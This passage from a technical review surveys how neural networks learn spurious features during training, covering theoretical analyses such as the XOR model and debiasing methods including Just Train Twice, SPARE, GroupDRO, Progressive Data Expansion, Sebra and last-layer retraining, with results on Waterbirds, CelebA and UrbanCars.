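They used images to test the effect of group sizes. They made two copies of a set of images and added a colour channel that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. With equal numbers from each copy, the channel carried no information about the label. When they took more images from one copy than the other, the network trained by gradient descent relied more on the channel.

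To explain why spurious features persist, Qiu and colleagues assume that the spurious part of the network stays at its best value while the core part learns. They add a lemma to explain why spurious neurons do not switch to the core feature. If a neuron's weights on the core entries are small enough compared with its weights on the spurious entries, those core weights receive no gradient. Such neurons take up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

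Barsbey and colleagues found that the assumption of a stable spurious part did not hold at high learning rates. In one run on coloured digits, a neuron's use of colour increased until single large updates abruptly reduced it. They attribute these updates to misclassified minority examples. The loss function determines the best weight for the spurious feature, but large updates can move the network far from it.

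### The XOR model

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove how ordinary SGD behaves from random initial weights up to a specified step, without dividing training into artificial stages or treating the network as linear.

Their inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or function (XOR), a parity of degree 2 with its sign reversed. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − m of the strings. The other entries are random. The network has two layers and is trained on new strings at every step.

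Each neuron has incoming weights and one outgoing weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar track the neuron's *spurious weight*, which is its incoming weight on the third entry, and its *core weight*, which is the part of its incoming weights that helps compute XOR. Training goes through three phases.

**Phase Ia.** Because the third entry usually equals the label, the gradient pushes each spurious weight towards the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight. About half of these weights start with the wrong sign, but they start so small that all the signs agree after a very short time. This time shrinks roughly as 1/√d for longer strings.

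**Phase Ib.** The spurious weight now grows exponentially. Up to constant factors, each step adds η × (spurious weight + θ), where η is the learning rate and θ is the size of the starting weights. The core weight also grows exponentially, but the fixed part of its step, which corresponds to ηθ for the spurious weight, is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. The core feature is therefore far behind but not yet suppressed. By the end of this phase, the network outputs the third entry for almost every string.

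**Phase II.** This phase takes up most of the training. The score in favour of the correct label is now close to +g for majority examples and −g for minority examples, where g is the average squared spurious weight. Each step changes the spurious weight by about:

η × spurious weight × (1 − m − φ(g))

The growth of g slows as the network becomes confident and would stop at g = log((1 − m)/m), the same value as in Qiu and colleagues' calculation. The growth rate of the core weight contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as g rises, so the spurious feature now suppresses learning of the core feature.

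By the main theorem, if m is much smaller than 1/log d, the network's accuracy at the end of Phase II tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as d grows. Glasgow had earlier proved that the same kind of network learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps when there is no spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trains for about as long without learning XOR. In one version of the theorem, with very small starting weights, it also trains on far more examples than Glasgow's network required.

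The theorem covers a particular point in training, so the network could still learn XOR later. The condition on m is also hard to apply to a real dataset. For d = 1,000, 1/log d is 0.14, and it is unclear from the theorem whether a minority share of 0.05 is "much smaller" than that. Only Phase II needs this condition, and the analysis of the first two phases also holds when m is constant. The early lead of the spurious feature is therefore better supported than its later dominance.

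### Crossing times for a constant minority share

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a minority share that does not shrink with d, which they call preliminary evidence. They simulated a network of 10 neurons on strings of 100 entries, with a learning rate of 0.05. When m was large enough, several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500. The spurious weights grew and then shrank, but never disappeared. The neurons separated into two groups, one for each feature, and the core group was larger when m was larger. In similar simulations with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly at the larger minority shares.

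The calculation follows one idealised neuron. It starts when the spurious weight has levelled off at √γ, where γ = log((1 − m)/m), while the core weight still has a small value w₀. The average error is then 2m(1 − m), as in the slow-down calculation. The size of the outgoing weight also matters, because a neuron with a larger outgoing weight has more effect on the score and receives a larger gradient. In the idealised equations, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate:

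R = 2m(1 − m)γ

It catches up with the spurious weight at the crossing time:

log(√γ / w₀) / R

At that moment, the neuron's score for a minority example changes from wrong to right. The table gives the crossing times for w₀ = 0.01. One time unit is 1/η steps, which is 20 steps at the learning rate used in the simulations.

| m | γ | R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
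| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.280 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 21 |

Up to m = 0.2, the core feature catches up sooner as minority examples increase. The slow-down predicts this, because more minority examples produce larger errors to drive core learning. But at m = 0.4 the crossing time rises again to 21, although the spurious feature is much weaker.

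The rise occurs because LaBonte and Muthukumar simplify the equations by setting the neuron's outgoing weight equal to its spurious weight, which is why γ appears in R. When the spurious feature is a poor predictor, its weight levels off at a low value, and so does the outgoing weight. The neuron then learns the core feature slowly because its outgoing weight is low. The crossing time goes to infinity as m approaches one half, yet Glasgow proved that a network learns XOR when the third entry carries no information.

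In Phase II of the proof, the two weights are almost equal because the spurious weight is by far the largest incoming weight. The assumption breaks down when the spurious feature is weak or the core weight has grown, since a real neuron's outgoing weight can grow along with its core weight. The crossing times are therefore most believable for small minority shares, and the increase at m = 0.4 does not give a reason to expect slower learning in practice.

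In the simplified equations, the spurious weight approaches its resting level without overshooting, and the growing core weight then pushes it down. This suggests a different order of events from the one LaBonte and Muthukumar first propose, in which the spurious weight overshoots its resting level and shrinks, giving the core feature a chance to grow. For a very large core weight, the spurious contribution to the score stops changing at γ/2, the same half-value as in the persistence calculation.

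### Bias that changes direction

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, analyse a simpler model, a linear classifier with a squared-error loss. This simplicity lets them solve the equations for the whole of training, and they prove that the solution becomes exact as the number of input dimensions grows.

Their data form two clouds of points with centres on opposite sides of the origin. A linear rule determines the labels, and it tilts slightly towards the line that joins the centres, so most points in one cloud are labelled +1 and most in the other are labelled −1. The spurious feature is the cloud a point belongs to, and the core feature is the linear rule.

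The classifier learns the two features on different timescales:

time to learn the spurious feature = 1/(η(v + Δ))

time to learn the core feature = 1/(ηΔ)

Here v is the squared distance of each centre from the origin, and Δ is the variance within a cloud. In the paper's example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and the spurious feature gives the right label for 90% of points. The classifier learns the spurious feature 161 times faster, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most.

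Jain and colleagues describe the spurious alignment as transient. The angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the centres starts small and then widens, until the weights are almost parallel to the correct rule. But their formulas show that the spurious component never shrinks if training starts from small weights. In the example, it levels off at about 0.20 while the rest of the weight vector grows from almost nothing to about 1.10, so only the spurious component's share falls.

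Even this small share matters, because the clouds are far apart. With these numbers, the formulas imply that the finished classifier labels only about one in eight minority points correctly. Much of this error comes from the squared-error loss. The average label in the positive cloud is 0.8, so the best linear fit gives an output near 0.8 at the cloud's centre, and only points far from the centre get a negative score. A small angle between the learned weights and the correct rule is therefore poor evidence that the classifier has stopped relying on the spurious feature.

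The same equations show that which of two clouds a classifier does better on can change more than once during training. Jain and colleagues gave each cloud its own labelling rule, with the two rules pointing in similar directions, and compared the losses. In one example, a compact cloud held 75% of the points and a more spread-out cloud held 25%. The classifier first did better on the compact cloud, where most points had the same label. It then did better on the spread-out cloud, whose larger variance gave a stronger learning signal. Finally, it did better on the compact cloud again because that cloud had more examples.

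Jain and colleagues tested these predictions by training two-layer networks to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated, with digits 0–4 as one group and 5–9 as the other. By changing the groups' sizes, brightness and label balance, they produced both single and double reversals in results averaged over 100 runs. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the brighter group had the lower loss early in training, but the darker group overtook it later if it was a large enough share of the data. The learning curves for different group sizes were almost identical for most of training and separated only near the end.

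## Training methods that act against spurious features from the start

When minority examples make up 5% of the training data, a network that has fitted the spurious feature learns the core feature at about a fifth of the normal speed. Most training methods designed to prevent this give the minority examples more influence. They differ in how they find those examples and in when they change the training. Discover and Cure, described earlier, creates artificial minority examples instead.

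### Early mistakes as a detector

Few datasets label the background of every image, so several methods use a network's early mistakes to find images that probably belong to the minority group. If the network learns the background first, the images it gets wrong at that stage should mostly come from that group.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. The first is meant to be as biased as possible, and its errors determine how much each image counts in training the second. The method, known as LfF, has two main parts:

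1. The biased network minimises (1 − p^q)/q for each image, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies the image's usual gradient by p^q, so images that the network already classifies confidently count for more.
2. The second network minimises the usual logarithmic loss, but each image has the weight L_B / (L_B + L_D). Here L_B is the biased network's logarithmic loss on the image and L_D is the second network's.

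The altered loss makes the biased network much more confident in the background. A calculation shows that, for a network that uses only the background, the altered loss divides the best score by 1 − q. At m = 0.05 and q = 0.7, that score rises from 2.94 to 9.8, which corresponds to near certainty.

Suppose that early in training the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on majority images and 5% on minority images, while the second network gives it 60% on both. Each majority image then gets a weight of 0.09 and each minority image a weight of 0.85. This weighting raises the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to 33% without using group labels.

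In practice the biased network is less biased than this. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) tested *Learning from Failure* again and found that even a 1% share of minority images interfered with learning the bias. The second network then gave some minority images too little weight. The paper proposed training several biased networks first and removing the images they flagged before training the detector.

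Timing is another difficulty. According to *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024), an ordinary network typically memorises the minority examples after a few epochs, and the difference between the groups in its representation then disappears. The network may still rely on the spurious feature after that, as the Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues did.

### Just Train Twice

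Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a simpler method that trains two networks one after the other instead of simultaneously. They trained the first network with ERM for a limited number of epochs and recorded which training images it misclassified. They then trained the second with ERM on a dataset containing many copies of each misclassified image and one copy of every other image.

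Their figures for Waterbirds make it possible to reconstruct roughly what the first network misclassified:

| Group | Training images | Misclassified (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 |

The method finds most of the waterbirds on land, but over half of the images it selects are waterbirds on water, which belong to the majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. When they left the waterbirds on water out of the repeated set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from balancing the two classes of bird rather than from breaking the link between bird and background.

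If the second training set contained each misclassified image 20 times, the minority share would rise from 5% to about 26%. The earlier formula, 4m(1 − m), implies that the network would then learn the core feature at 76% of the normal speed instead of 19%. Which images are selected within each group seems to matter little, since worst-group accuracy was still 86% when Liu and colleagues replaced each selected image with a random one from the same group.

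The method depends on stopping the first network at the right time. On Waterbirds, training it for 40 to 60 epochs worked well, while shorter and longer training gave worse results. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings using validation images with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%, and LfF's fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. The method therefore still needs group labels, though fewer than fully supervised methods do.

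Liu and colleagues also tried updating the list of misclassified images while the second network trained. Updating it every 10 epochs reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, and every 20 epochs to 72.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. The researchers did not establish the cause, but one possible reason is that the second network's mistakes depend less on the background than the first network's, so they are less useful for identifying the minority group.

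### SPARE

SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks at the network's outputs instead of only its mistakes. It follows from their proof that majority and minority examples receive different outputs early in training:

1. Train a network with ERM for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, divide the training images into clusters according to the network's outputs.
3. Train with ERM again, drawing images from small clusters more often and images from large clusters less often.

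If the clusters for landbirds matched the two backgrounds exactly, each of the 184 landbirds on water could appear about 19 times as often as each of the 3,498 on land. The method bases the strength of this correction on how clearly the clusters separate.

Yang and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of these methods on four datasets. The coloured-digit dataset has a minority share of 0.5%. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars with two spurious features, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. GroupDRO uses the group label of every training image.

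| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 76.9% |
| GroupDRO | 89.9% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 75.2% |

These results date from 2020 to 2024, several are copied from earlier papers, and they are useful mainly as history. They also vary between studies. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* lists 77.0% for LfF on coloured digits, while Yang and colleagues list 0% with the same minority share.

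A change in training can reduce reliance on one spurious feature while increasing reliance on another, so a single measure of reliance can mislead. On UrbanCars, when Yang and colleagues used the mistakes from epoch 1 for Just Train Twice, a mismatched background lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and a mismatched object lowered it by 13.3. When they used the mistakes from epoch 2, the drop rose to 23.3 points for the background and fell to 5.3 for the object. With SPARE, the drops were 5.3 points for the background and 3.1 for the object.

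The networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars started from ImageNet weights, so feature learning had begun before epochs 1 and 2. For the nine-class ImageNet task, Yang and colleagues trained from random weights and separated the groups at epoch 8. On this task, SPARE raised accuracy on frogs without their usual background from 80.8% to 92.3%.

The main evidence for all three methods is accuracy at the end of training, which supports removal only in the sense that the outputs depend less on the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues also tracked outputs during training, but in the ERM network that serves as the detector. On coloured digits, colour almost completely determined that network's outputs up to epoch 2. These measurements show when reliance on the spurious feature begins under ERM, but not how it changes in the network that SPARE trains afterwards.

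### When early mistakes do not reveal the minority group

Qiu and colleagues tested how well these detectors work when the spurious feature is almost as hard to learn as the core feature. After every epoch of training the first network, they used each method to predict which examples belonged to the minority group. They compared the predicted group with the true one using the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A perfect prediction scores 1. If the two sets are equally large, a score of 0.5 means that two thirds of the predicted examples are correct.

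Just Train Twice and SPARE identified the minority group well when the spurious feature was much simpler than the core feature, as in the parity task. The score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch on two harder datasets: the staircase task with 60,000 fixed strings, described earlier, and a dataset that stacked photographs of cats or dogs (core) with photographs of trucks or cars (spurious), with m = 0.05.

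Because the network learns the two staircases at the same time, it can get a majority string wrong when it has not yet learned the harder steps of either. It can also get a minority string right because it has already learned part of the core function. The strings it gets wrong at any one epoch therefore come from both groups.

A method can work despite a low Jaccard score. From the Waterbirds counts above, the score for Just Train Twice is about 0.31, yet the method raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. The retraining results are stronger evidence of failure than the scores: even with the best guess from any epoch, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the photographs, and Qiu and colleagues report no improvement over the original network.

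Some versions did considerable harm, evidently because repeating the wrong examples can make a network worse at the core task. Qiu and colleagues tried four debiasing methods on balanced staircase data, where the methods scored between about 35% and 64%, compared with 78% for ERM. On the photographs, the four methods scored between 39% and 58%, compared with 69% for ERM.

Minority examples tended to have high losses, so ranking examples by loss still gave some information about which ones were in the minority. But deciding how many of the top-ranked examples to select requires knowing the minority share. Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks hide these problems because their spurious features are unusually easy to learn.

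### Group labels and balanced training

Methods that use group labels do not need to detect the minority group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with the Waterbirds dataset, minimises the highest average loss among the groups.

In the simple model from the previous section, this removes the benefit of using the background. Any positive spurious score raises the minority group's loss, which is already the higher of the two, so the best spurious score is zero no matter how strong the core feature is. Training on groups of equal size has the same effect.

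GroupDRO assumes that the network cannot memorise examples. A large network can reduce every group's training loss to nearly zero by memorising the minority images, which leaves GroupDRO nothing to correct. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* that the outcome depended strongly on the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a heavy penalty on large weights, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a much lighter penalty, it reached 77.3%.

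They explain the difference by noting that a network that fits the small groups quickly has by then seen only part of the large groups, which then dominate later updates. However, they changed the learning rate and the weight penalty together, so either could be responsible. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite effect of learning rate under ERM, where higher rates reduced reliance on spurious features.

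Discarding data until all groups are the same size can work about as well as GroupDRO. Deng and colleagues trained a network on 224 Waterbirds images, 56 from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 70.0% for ERM on all 4,795 images. Training on so few images is possible because the network starts from ImageNet weights.

### Why the order of the data could matter

Deng and colleagues also proved a theorem about which feature a network learns first. In their setting, each input has three patches, which can appear in any order. One contains the core feature with strength β_c, one contains the spurious feature with strength β_s, and one contains noise. A two-layer network multiplies each patch by each neuron's weights, cubes each product and adds up the results.

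A neuron's alignment with a feature measures how strongly its weights point in that feature's direction. Early in training, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, each step increases the alignment by η × A × (alignment)², where η is the learning rate and A lies in these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest A | Highest A |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | β_s³(1 − 2m) | β_s³(1 − m) |
| Core | β_c³(1 − m) | β_c³ |

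Because growth depends on the square of the alignment, a modest lead soon becomes very large. If both alignments start at the same value, the spurious feature is twice as strong, and m = 0.02, then the spurious feature's A is at least 7.7 times the core feature's. By the time the spurious alignment rises sharply, the core alignment has grown by only about 15%. According to the theorem, the network has then learned the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core feature, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

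The network learns the spurious feature first if β_c³ is less than β_s³(1 − 2m). This requires the spurious feature to be about 4% stronger than the core feature at m = 0.05, and 71% stronger at m = 0.4. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even when minority examples are rare, which Deng and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with m = 0.02.

The theorem covers training only through the spurious feature's rapid growth, so it cannot show whether the core feature catches up later. But it suggests that balancing the groups could change the order in which the features are learned. With balanced groups, the lower bound on the spurious feature's growth is zero and, by a further lemma, the gradient in the spurious feature's direction is zero from the first step. The majority and minority examples push the spurious weight in opposite directions, and their effects cancel.

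### Progressive Data Expansion

Progressive Data Expansion (PDE) uses this result by starting on balanced data and adding the rest later:

1. Train on a subset in which every group is as large as the smallest one.
2. Add a few new examples, drawn as evenly as possible from the groups, and train on the enlarged set at a lower learning rate.
3. Repeat the second step, and keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

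Deng and colleagues tracked the alignments in their simulation throughout training. Under ERM, the network rapidly learned the spurious feature. Under PDE, it learned the core feature during the balanced stage and kept learning it afterwards. The alignments are more informative than final accuracy because, in such a small network, they show what the neurons have learned as well as what the outputs depend on. They support the claim that the network trained with PDE largely avoided learning the spurious feature, rather than learning it and then losing it.

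They credit part of the effect to momentum, a running average of past gradients that the optimiser uses for each update. Momentum from the balanced stage should keep pushing the network towards the core feature. Their simulation gives only weak support for this explanation:

| Training in the simulation (m = 0.02) | Worst-group accuracy | With momentum reset after the balanced stage |
|---|---|---|
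| ERM | 0.0% | – |
| Balanced stage, then all the data at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Balanced stage, then gradual additions (PDE) | 93.0% | 92.5% |

Adding the data gradually mattered far more than keeping the momentum. Resetting the optimiser did make accuracy fall quickly on Waterbirds. But momentum alone is unlikely to explain a lasting benefit, because at a typical setting, where each step keeps 90% of the old average, less than 1% of the balanced stage's contribution remains after 50 steps.

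PDE's balanced stage brought worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA, and the data added in the second stage raised it to 90.3% and 91.0%. Increasing the second stage's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowered the final Waterbirds result to 85.4%.

The Waterbirds experiment does not test whether a network that learns the core feature first avoids relying on the spurious one later, because the chosen network had probably seen only a fraction of the unbalanced data. Deng and colleagues stopped after training equivalent to about nine passes through the full dataset, and they added ten images at a time. If the network went through the enlarged set at least once after each addition, there was time for at most about 70 additions. The network would then have trained on fewer than 1,000 of the 4,795 images, and about 25% of those would still have been minority images.

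Much longer training on all the data would still push the network toward some reliance on the background, because this reliance lowers the ERM loss at m = 0.05 even when the core feature is strong. The change might be very slow, because the gradients would already be small. Deng and colleagues' results are consistent with a network that has not yet trained long enough to develop this reliance.

### Ranking examples by when a network learns them

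The methods so far divide examples into a few groups. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) rank examples on a finer scale, from those with the strongest spurious features to those with the weakest. They assume that an example is easier to learn when it has more spurious features that agree with its label.

In each epoch, the ranking network drops every example whose correct label already has a probability above a threshold, then trains on the rest, giving more weight to the easier ones. The epoch in which an example drops out determines its rank.

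Dropping most of the images whose background matches the label leaves a set in which a much larger share of images have a mismatched background. The network then has to unlearn the background to keep reducing its loss, whereas under ERM, using the background would continue to lower the loss on the majority images.

After each stage of training on UrbanCars, Kappiyath and colleagues recorded how often the network's answers matched the car, the background and the nearby object in data where the three were independent. Both ERM and Sebra learned the background first. Sebra's reliance on the background then fell more sharply than ERM's, and its accuracy on the object and the car peaked higher. Under ERM, reliance on the object and recognition of the car rose together, much like the overlapping phases in the staircase experiments.

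This is one of the clearest measurements of an intervention reducing a network's reliance on a spurious feature after that reliance has developed. However, the curves are for the network that produces the ranking, not the one Kappiyath and colleagues recommend using. They also cover only the network's outputs, so it could have stopped using the background while still encoding it in its representation.

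Sebra ranked the UrbanCars examples accurately, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means perfect agreement. A ranking based on how soon an ordinary ERM network learned each example scored 0.12. Most of the improvement came from dropping learned examples, which raised the score to 0.79 without the extra weighting.

The final network then learns from pairs of images of the same class. Training pulls together the representations of images with different ranks, which probably differ in their spurious features, and pushes apart those of images with the same rank. Unlike reweighting, this acts on the representation as well as the output. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 33.2% under ERM to 73.8%, slightly below the 75.7% for GroupDRO. On a version of CelebA with age and gender as spurious features, it rose from 36.0% to 65.3%. The representation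 might also contain less of the spurious feature, but accuracy figures cannot confirm that.

### Selecting a tenth of the data

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* leaves the final training method unchanged and alters only the data. It first trains two networks to score the difficulty of each image's spurious and core features separately:

1. Train a spurious network, giving more weight after each epoch to the images with the lowest loss. An image's average loss over training is its spurious score.
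2. Freeze that network and train a core network, adding the logarithm of the frozen network's probabilities to its scores. An image's average loss in this stage is its core score.
3. Select the images with high spurious scores, most of which should be minority images. Fill the remaining places with majority images, chosen by their core scores.
4. Train a new network with ERM on the selected images.

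The second step gives the core network little to learn from the background. If the frozen network assigns 95% probability to the correct label for a waterbird on water, the combined loss is low before the core network has learned anything. For a waterbird on land, the frozen network assigns high probability to the wrong label, and the bird is the most useful feature the core network can use to correct it.

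The table compares the worst-group accuracy of ERM networks trained on different data. All the ERM runs balance the classes, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| Random 10% with balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| 10% selected by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |

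The improvement depends on the composition of the selected tenth, not on using less data, since a random tenth gives much worse results than the full dataset. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so a selection containing all 240 minority images would be half minority images. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, selecting by either of the two scores works about as well as random selection with group labels. On coloured digits it works better, although the result for the balanced selection varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points.

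Plain ERM can therefore produce a network that relies little on the spurious feature if using that feature does not help it fit the training data. The whole procedure still takes substantial compute because it has to train two other networks on the full dataset before the selection. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

The researchers did track reliance during training, but again under ordinary ERM. Every few epochs, they recorded a network's scores on images of landbirds on land, given the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The score from the background settled much sooner than the score from the bird. Worst-group accuracy at the end of training does not show whether the network trained on the selected images never came to rely on the background or did so briefly and then stopped. Repeating the measurement during that network's training would show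 which happened.

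## Retraining and fine-tuning a model that has already learned a spurious feature

The methods above either act while a network is learning or discard the first network and train another. Someone who discovers a spurious feature in a finished model may have only that model and a little extra data. They can refit the last layer, continue training without the examples that taught the feature, or fine-tune every layer by training the network further on new data, usually in small steps.

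The outcome of retraining depends on how many layers change and what the new data contain. If the spurious feature appears equally often with every label, the new data break the correlation. If the feature is absent, training does not penalise the network for using it. If the new data still contain the old correlation, using the feature still lowers the loss.

### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

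Last-layer retraining changes the least. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to their representations, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
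5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random selections and average the weights.

The tests used two image datasets and two text datasets. In CivilComments, one of the text datasets, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, refitted | Worst group, GroupDRO | Average, ERM | Average, refitted |
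|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These scores are from 2022 and don't reflect the best current methods, but they show that an encoder trained with no precautions can support about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained with GroupDRO. The drop in average accuracy is expected, because the spurious feature usually predicts the correct label in the groups that dominate the average.

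Networks often represented the core feature even when training had never required it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against a plain grey background. Pretraining on ImageNet explains much of that result, but they also trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten digit (the spurious feature) on a second picture (the core feature), with the two agreeing in every training image. These networks misclassified every example in the worst group, yet refitting the last layer could still recover the core feature when the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. Refitting failed when the second picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

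Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of trained networks to find out what GroupDRO changes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO before refitting, and 91.1% for ERM and 90% for GroupDRO after it. The best GroupDRO networks gained almost nothing from refitting, so their last layers were already close to optimal. Most of GroupDRO's advantage therefore seems to come from how the last layer weights the features.

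In their experiments, worst-group accuracy got worse late in training with several methods, but stopping early made little difference once the last layer was refitted. The length of ERM training also had little effect on worst-group accuracy after refitting. Late in training, the last layer may therefore come to weight the spurious feature more heavily while the encoder keeps the core feature intact.

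These accuracy figures don't measure whether the encoder retains the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues tested that separately and found that ERM training had no consistent effect on how well the feature could be predicted from the representation for Waterbirds or satellite images. On CelebA, however, gender became harder to predict for many of the networks, although nothing in the training was designed to remove it.

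### What refitting does to the weights

Qiu and colleagues examined the networks they had trained on strings, where they could tell which neurons corresponded to which feature. They refitted the last layer once on data with the original correlation and once on balanced data, and compared the average size of the weights.

| Last layer | Parity, core neurons | Parity, spurious neurons | Staircase, core neurons | Staircase, spurious neurons |
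|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ERM | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

All the weights shrank, so their ratios are more informative than their sizes. On the parity task, the core weights were 1.6 times the spurious ones after ERM and 57 times after refitting on balanced data. On the staircase task, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 17. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the best spurious score on balanced data is zero.

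Last-layer retraining thus removes the spurious feature from the last layer's weighting, which removes most of its influence on the outputs. The frozen encoder still retains the feature, as in the toy bird network with w_s = 0, so fitting a new last layer to biased data can bring back some of the reliance. In the middle row of the table, refitting on the original data left weights of 0.16 and 0.08 on the spurious neurons, 16 and 8 times as large as after balanced refitting.

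Qiu and colleagues also tried the method on the harder staircase task and on the stacked photographs of animals and vehicles that had defeated Just Train Twice. Converted to accuracy on balanced data, their results are:

| Task | ERM | ERM, last layer refitted | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| Animals stacked with vehicles | 69% | 78% | 85% |

Refitting closed about a third of the gap on the strings and about half on the photographs. The rest presumably comes from the encoder.

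Reliance on texture in ImageNet networks is a larger-scale example. Kirichenko and colleagues used test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of them by shape. Retraining only its last layer on ImageNet pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%, so retraining the last layer achieved about a fifth of that improvement. Texture is a partly legitimate clue to what an object is, so this isn't a clean case of a spurious feature.

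### Deleting the examples that taught the feature

When a network has learned a spurious feature from a few training examples, one possible remedy is to delete those examples and continue training. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied how few examples a network needs to learn such a feature. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint random noise, to between one and several thousand training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images.

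To measure reliance, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest random pattern, one to three altered training images were enough to increase this share significantly. Patterns spread over the whole image were generally easier to learn than small ones. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

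One image in 60,000 can influence the network, probably because no other image contradicts it. In Waterbirds, the 240 minority images push the network away from relying on the background, but a pattern that appears with only one class has no minority images to do this.

The same reasoning suggests that only deleting the images with the spurious feature will undo little of what the model learned from them. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for a linear classifier. As in the earlier formula for the last layer, each example's gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs. Suppose a corner pixel was bright in the deleted images and is zero in all the others. The gradient for that pixel's weight is then always zero, so the weight keeps its old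 value however long training continues.

A penalty on large weights would shrink the weight on the spurious feature, but very slowly at common settings. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.0001, each step reduces the weight by a millionth of its value. Halving it would take about 693,000 steps, or roughly 1,500 passes through 60,000 images in batches of 128.

This argument is about linear models and does not measure deletion in a deep network. In a deep network, later training also changes weights that the pattern shares with ordinary images, so the response to the pattern could increase or decrease, but nothing in the cleaned data would push it consistently towards zero. Retraining from scratch without the altered images avoids this problem but requires repeating the full training run.

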